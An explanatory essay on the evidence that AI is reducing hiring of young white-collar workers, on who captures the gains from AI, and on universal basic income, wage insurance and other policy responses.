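Peter McCrory, the head of economics at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Unemployment had risen no faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude, the company's AI model, automates than among other workers. McCrory attributes this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. He found no job in the US government's catalogue of occupations in which Claude handles every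 task.

McCrory's employer sells the product in question, but its chief executive, Amodei, has repeatedly warned of mass job losses, so McCrory was not following a company line. He also predicted that AI will not have made unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027. Even if he is right, Hinton could still be right about 2030.

Comparisons of this kind miss people looking for their first job. Official statistics classify unemployed people by the last job they held, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count as an unemployed paralegal or programmer. If employers respond to AI by no longer hiring beginners, the effect will show up first in hiring data.

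### The jobs that young people aren't getting

When Hinton told Bartlett in June 2025 that displacement had begun, he had little evidence besides a magazine article about struggling graduates. Better evidence appeared two months later and has grown stronger since. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month, all at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The latest version, from August 2026, includes data through June 2026.

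Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

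Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Since 2022, young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose those jobs, as have other workers. Reduced hiring is compatible with Hinton's account, since an office that needs fewer clerks can cut their number by not replacing those who leave. The loss would then take years to appear in the unemployment figures.

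The study also used records of what people ask Claude to do, which distinguish handing a task over to AI from working on it together. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but held steady or rose where they mostly use AI as a helper. This difference is the best sign in the data that AI itself is involved, because neither higher interest rates nor overhiring during the pandemic would be expected to produce it.

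However, other explanations account for part of the gap. The table compares young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for other differences between the occupations. It covers firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the estimate allows for | Gap, ages 22–25 | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | strong |
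| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | strong |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | strong |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | weak |
| All three together | −8.0 points | not distinguishable from zero |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but allowing for education halves it. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would have nothing to do with AI. Or AI may be good at what universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The second possibility has some support, because young workers also lost ground in exposed occupations that few graduates enter.

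Over-hiring after the pandemic began is also a partial explanation. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others up to mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that loss look like the end of a boom. The remaining 17 or so were lost after November 2022 and left young workers in exposed jobs below their 2018–19 position.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms. For 2022 to 2024, the payroll data show a gap of 13 points, but a national census survey shows only 2. The two sources match closely for professional services, information and finance, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

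Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is harder to reconcile with AI as the cause. It found the same decline among young people in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots contributed no more to it than firms that hadn't. Something other than AI could be reducing junior hiring everywhere. Firms without chatbots could also have lost business to rivals that had them, or hired less because they expected to automate soon. Comparing the two groups would miss both effects.

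In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, reported the same pattern on a larger scale. According to Irwin and Brown's account of the report, *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

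The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that growth would have continued as before. The fall of 700,000 doesn't, but it started five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. As evidence that AI contributed, they can cite job adverts. In the year to June 2026, the share of adverts that were for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, and barely changed elsewhere.

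Goldman Sachs reached a similar view in October. The bank sees slower hiring in sectors exposed to AI, with young workers worst affected, while data-centre work makes up for some of the losses, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). Those gains may not last, because the bank expects the boost from data-centre spending to peak by early 2027. Comparing sectors can't separate the effect of AI from other causes of slower hiring in technology and finance.

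Beginners learn from routine work, so having fewer first jobs could cause problems later. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) worries that AI "may be eliminating the way in" to occupations that it doesn't replace, though he offers no figures. If he is right, employers could be short of experienced staff in ten years, even if AI has replaced none of them.

### Old models and rough measures

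Most of this research compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so its results depend on how well exposure is measured. The main ratings in the ADP study date from the time of GPT-4 and estimate which tasks a language model could do or speed up. They don't record whether anybody uses AI for those tasks. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) therefore counts only tasks for which people have been observed using AI at work, and finds that AI could in theory do a much broader range. Ratings also don't separate jobs that AI would replace from jobs that it would make more productive. If they misclassify occupations, a real effect can look smaller than it is.

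The age of the data matters even more, because Danish workers in 2024 had chatbots that mostly answered one question at a time, whereas the leading models of late 2026 can work through long tasks on their own. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as Hinton says, it grew about elevenfold between December 2024, when the Danish records end, and December 2026. A finding that the earlier systems did not reduce anyone's working hours is weak evidence of how systems that can do a clerk's afternoon of work unsupervised will affect hours.

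But that explanation doesn't apply to the American figures for 2026. Models improved greatly between July 2025 and June 2026, while the gap for young workers in the ADP data grew from 15% to 19%. Firms may be slow to reorganise, as they were with earlier technologies, in which case Hinton has the timing wrong and larger job losses are coming. Or, as Garicano argues, the parts of a job that better models can't take over may be holding employers back, in which case progress in AI alone won't cause those losses.

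Dismissals would help to tell the two apart. Employers can stop hiring beginners for many reasons, and they do so in most downturns. It would be much stronger evidence for Hinton's claim if they began dismissing experienced clerks and call-centre staff while customers were still writing and calling as often as before. Payroll records up to the middle of 2026 showed no sign of this.

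## Who would gain, and whether a basic income is an answer

Hinton thinks the owners of companies will collect most of what AI saves, while the people it replaces become poorer. He was cautious about this soon after he left Google in 2023, saying in PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society* that higher productivity ought to help everybody but "might just help the rich". By September 2025 he was more definite. He told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers, which would "make a few people much richer and most people poorer", as quoted by Ma (2026) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*.

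### Who collects the savings

In the Singju Post transcript of his June 2025 interview with Bartlett, Hinton says that a big rise in productivity would make everyone better off in a society that shared things fairly. But when a company replaces people with AI, those people lose out, while the company and its AI supplier gain.

Hinton's account leaves out customers, who gain when strong competition forces firms to pass savings on as lower prices. If his niece works for a public health service like Britain's, the money saved on letters could pay for nurses. His account fits better where a few firms dominate a market and can keep their prices up.

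He also thinks the AI industry has to replace workers to recover what it is spending. When Bloomberg asked him in October 2025 whether the investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he replied, "I believe that it can't" (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*). Forecasts at the time put capital spending by Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon at $420 billion for the next financial year, up from $360 billion.

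Recovering that huge sum wouldn't require mass unemployment. American employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so $420 billion is about 3% of the US wage bill, and these companies sell worldwide. They would need more than $420 billion to cover running costs and make a profit, but they could earn much of it from employers whose staff produce more with AI and keep their jobs, as weavers did for generations after mills bought power looms.

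Hinton told the Financial Times that "the capitalist system" is to blame for this, not AI. He told Bartlett that capitalism has "done very well for us", but he wants regulation strong enough that companies can profit only by doing things that are good for people. He believes the law obliges companies to maximise profits. That overstates the duty, since American company directors have wide discretion, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic, both public benefit corporations, must also consider a stated public purpose. Competition may still push companies towards profit.

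Acemoglu shares the worry about inequality, but he told Lichtenberg that talk of capitalism is "brainless" because the word covers economies as different as Sweden's and Honduras's. He blames an "enormous increase" in corporate power and monopoly. In his view, a country can change who gains from AI without giving up private companies or markets. Hinton's view is closer to this than his remark about the system implies, since he told Bloomberg that the problem is "how we organize society".

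In November 2026 Hinton reportedly said that mass unemployment is an unintended result of AI company leaders trying to make huge profits. The evidence for this remark is weak, because it comes from a Sina Finance article that credits the technology site InfoQ and carries a notice that AI wrote it. But the remark fits what he had said before. Fore quotes him as saying that technology leaders are "betting on AI replacing a lot of workers", and a company can make that bet without wanting anyone to stay unemployed. He explains the industry's record on safety in a similar way, saying in International Business Times' *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off* (2026) that executives understand the dangers but put profits first.

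In his TIME essay, Hinton also warned that greater inequality will "provide a breeding ground for violent populists". Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found some support for part of this in 13 western European countries, where people whose work was more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. But voting for a party is very different from violence, and the study measured the threat to people's own jobs rather than the gap between rich and poor.

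### Falling behind while still in work

Owners could take most of the gains even if hardly anyone lost a job. Suppose a company sells $100 worth of goods and pays $60 of that in wages. With AI, the same staff produce $130 worth for the same pay, so the labour share falls from 60% to 46%. In Restrepo's model, the labour share keeps falling towards zero even though everyone who wants work has a job.

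Britain may have gone through something like this during the Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages grew faster than output per worker between 1840 and 1900, by 123% compared with 90%, but only after a sixty-year lag that was longer than most working lives.

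Historians dispute both the figures and what they mean. Gregory Clark used different prices and found that real wages grew considerably faster. Allen defended the lower estimates, arguing that Clark's price index was flawed. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) accepts that workers could buy little more than before, but finds that labour's share of income hardly changed. The things workers bought, above all food, had become more expensive relative to what they produced. Their wages roughly kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of their products. If Crafts is right, factory owners didn't take the workers' share, and the Industrial Revolution is poor evidence for Hinton's claim about who gains.

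In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give two reasons why wages later rose. New industries such as the railways created many new tasks for people, and workers used trade unions and the vote to claim a larger share of the gains. Both would be harder to repeat if Hinton is right about AI. The railways needed drivers, clerks and station staff, but he expects AI to do most of the new work too. Strikes would also put little pressure on employers who could use AI to manage without the strikers.

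### Hinton's view of a basic income

Hinton has supported a UBI since at least May 2024, when he said in the BBC's *We’ll need universal basic income* that people in Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, had consulted him. "I advised them that universal basic income was a good idea," he said. He was concerned about inequality because he expected AI to create wealth but thought it would go to the rich and not to the people who lost their jobs.

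In June 2025 Hinton told Bartlett that a universal basic income (UBI) was "a good start" and "stops people starving", but that for many people, who they are is tied up with their job. That September he told the Financial Times that a UBI "won't deal with human dignity". Ma presents this remark as a dismissal of the idea, but Hinton had expressed the same reservation in June while supporting a UBI. He considers a UBI necessary but not enough, and by September he was stressing its limits.

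An experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022), *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, supports Hinton's point about dignity. They randomly gave Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work, a similar amount of cash without work, or neither. Work improved the refugees' mental wellbeing much more than cash did, and about two thirds of those who had worked were willing to work for a time without pay. But people in a refugee camp have very little else to do, so work may matter more to them than to people with other ways to spend their time.

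Much may also depend on whether other people still have jobs. Losing a job is humiliating partly because other people still have theirs. Retirement is easier to bear because people expect it, and Hinton says he left Google partly because there was a lot on Netflix he hadn't watched. But he had worked for 55 years, and a paralegal who loses her job at 30 would not have a long career to look back on.

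### What it would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 financial year. The payments would take 62% of that revenue, and the government already spends more than it collects.

The net cost would be lower, because many people would pay back in tax what they received. A flat tax of 25% on the $13 trillion wage bill, added to existing taxes, would cover the whole sum. Someone earning $48,000 would break even, paying $12,000 more in tax and getting $12,000 back. Lower earners would gain and higher earners would lose. The government could also cut other benefits, but Social Security pays retired Americans about $2,000 a month on average, so replacing it with a UBI would make most pensioners poorer.

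Taxing wages would become a poor way to pay for a UBI if AI replaced routine intellectual work, as Hinton expects. If the wage bill halved, the extra tax would have to rise from 25% to 50%, which would give employers even less reason to create jobs and workers even less reason to take them. The government would also have less money for the rest of its budget, because individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from pay.

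The money would have to come from profits or wealth instead. US companies make roughly $4 trillion a year in pre-tax profits, so a UBI of this size would take about four fifths of that today. Hinton expects profits to soar, which would make it much more affordable. His two claims are therefore more compatible than critics of the cost acknowledge. But a government would still have to tax the winners, who can move profits abroad and lobby against the tax.

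### What the cash trial found

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, helped fund the largest American trial of regular cash payments. Over three years, it gave 3,000 people either $1,000 or $50 a month, according to TechSpot. The non-profit OpenResearch ran the trial in Texas and Illinois from late 2020 and chose 1,000 people at random for the larger payment. All participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes.

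In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) reported that the people who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their incomes, excluding the payments, were about $1,500 a year lower. They didn't find better jobs. A companion study found that the money reduced stress and made food easier to afford, but that these benefits mostly faded after the first year.

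The trial is good evidence that people wouldn't stop working if the state gave them $1,000 a month. But if AI had taken most of the jobs, people working an hour less would matter little, and might even leave some work for others. The participants could find jobs and knew the payments would end, so most had good reason to keep working. The trial also couldn't show how wages, rents or taxes would change if everyone received the money. And its participants lived among people with jobs, so it is a poor test of what Hinton says about dignity.

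### Other ways to share the gains

Altman no longer thinks cash is enough. In May 2026 he told The Atlantic that fixed payments alone could not handle the economic changes AI will bring (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He prefers public wealth funds, which would give citizens a stake in AI companies, or "universal basic compute", a share of computing power that people could use, sell or give away. A fixed amount of computing power would be a bad substitute for a pension because its price could fall very quickly, whereas an ownership stake would grow if profits grew.

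Buying the stake would be difficult. At a return of 4% a year, a fund would need about $81 trillion to pay every American adult $1,000 a month, which is more than all listed US companies were worth at the end of 2025. A smaller fund could still be useful. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. But a government that waits until AI has replaced many workers would have to buy the shares at a higher price.

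Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, says that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could fund a UBI by taxing "relevant companies", which would include his own, or by raising capital gains tax (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). A tax on AI companies is easy to explain but could miss much of the money, since Hinton expects the firms that use AI to profit as well. A capital gains tax would reach the owners of both kinds of firm, but only when they sell their shares. Robert Reich, an economist and former US labour secretary quoted by Knight, mentions the option of taxing wealth and spending the money on childcare, elder care and health care. That would also pay for jobs of a kind that Hinton thinks will last.

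Amodei suggests wage insurance for people who lose a job and find a lower-paid one, which would make up part of the difference. If a paralegal on $60,000 had to take a job at $40,000, insurance that covered half the loss would pay her $10,000 a year for a limited time. The United States has tried this for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that it got people back to work sooner and probably paid for itself. Wage insurance would suit the milder future that many economists expect, but it wouldn't help someone who can't find a job.

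Shorter hours would spread the remaining work among more people. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, the UBI campaigner Santens (2026) proposes taxing companies that automate unless they share the gains, for example through a 32-hour week at full pay. He draws on Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas's paper *The AI Layoff Trap*, which argues that competition drives firms to automate even when they know it will hurt them. An employer who dismisses staff saves all of their wages but loses only a little in sales, because those workers spent most of their pay at other businesses.

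A company that pays people the same for 32 hours as for 40 needs them to produce 25% more per hour, which AI could plausibly achieve in many offices. A fivefold gain, like the one for complaint letters, would mean an eight-hour week if the work were shared equally. Few employers would voluntarily pay everyone a full salary for that week, because they would then save nothing by using AI.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have compared many of these policies. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, assess eleven of them, and a related paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24. The paper recommends starting with a negative income tax, which pays the full amount to people with no income and reduces the payment as they earn. With a guarantee of $12,000 that shrinks by 50 cents per dollar earned, payments would stop at an income of $24,000. This would cost far less up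 front than a UBI, and the government could expand it if jobs disappeared. However, the ranking of policies comes from an evaluation by several software agents, so it is closer to a structured opinion than to evidence from trying the policies.

Acemoglu would rather change what companies build. He told Lichtenberg that AI should let workers do things they couldn't do before, creating new tasks instead of only speeding up old ones. Taxes currently discourage this. With Andrea Manera and Restrepo, he estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more but equipment and software at only about 5%, so a company could gain by replacing a worker even with a slightly less efficient machine. Evening out those rates would make sense whether or not Hinton is right. It would also do more for dignity than a UBI, because people would keep their jobs. But it works only while people can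 add something useful, and Hinton doubts they will be able to for long in routine intellectual work.

Governments had done little about any of this by late 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*, reports that Jason Stockwood, a British minister, called for a universal basic income to cushion job losses from AI, but it was not government policy. Ireland has gone further, but only for artists. In 2026 it launched a permanent version of a scheme that pays 2,000 artists €325 a week, which it first tried in 2022 to help the arts recover from the pandemic.
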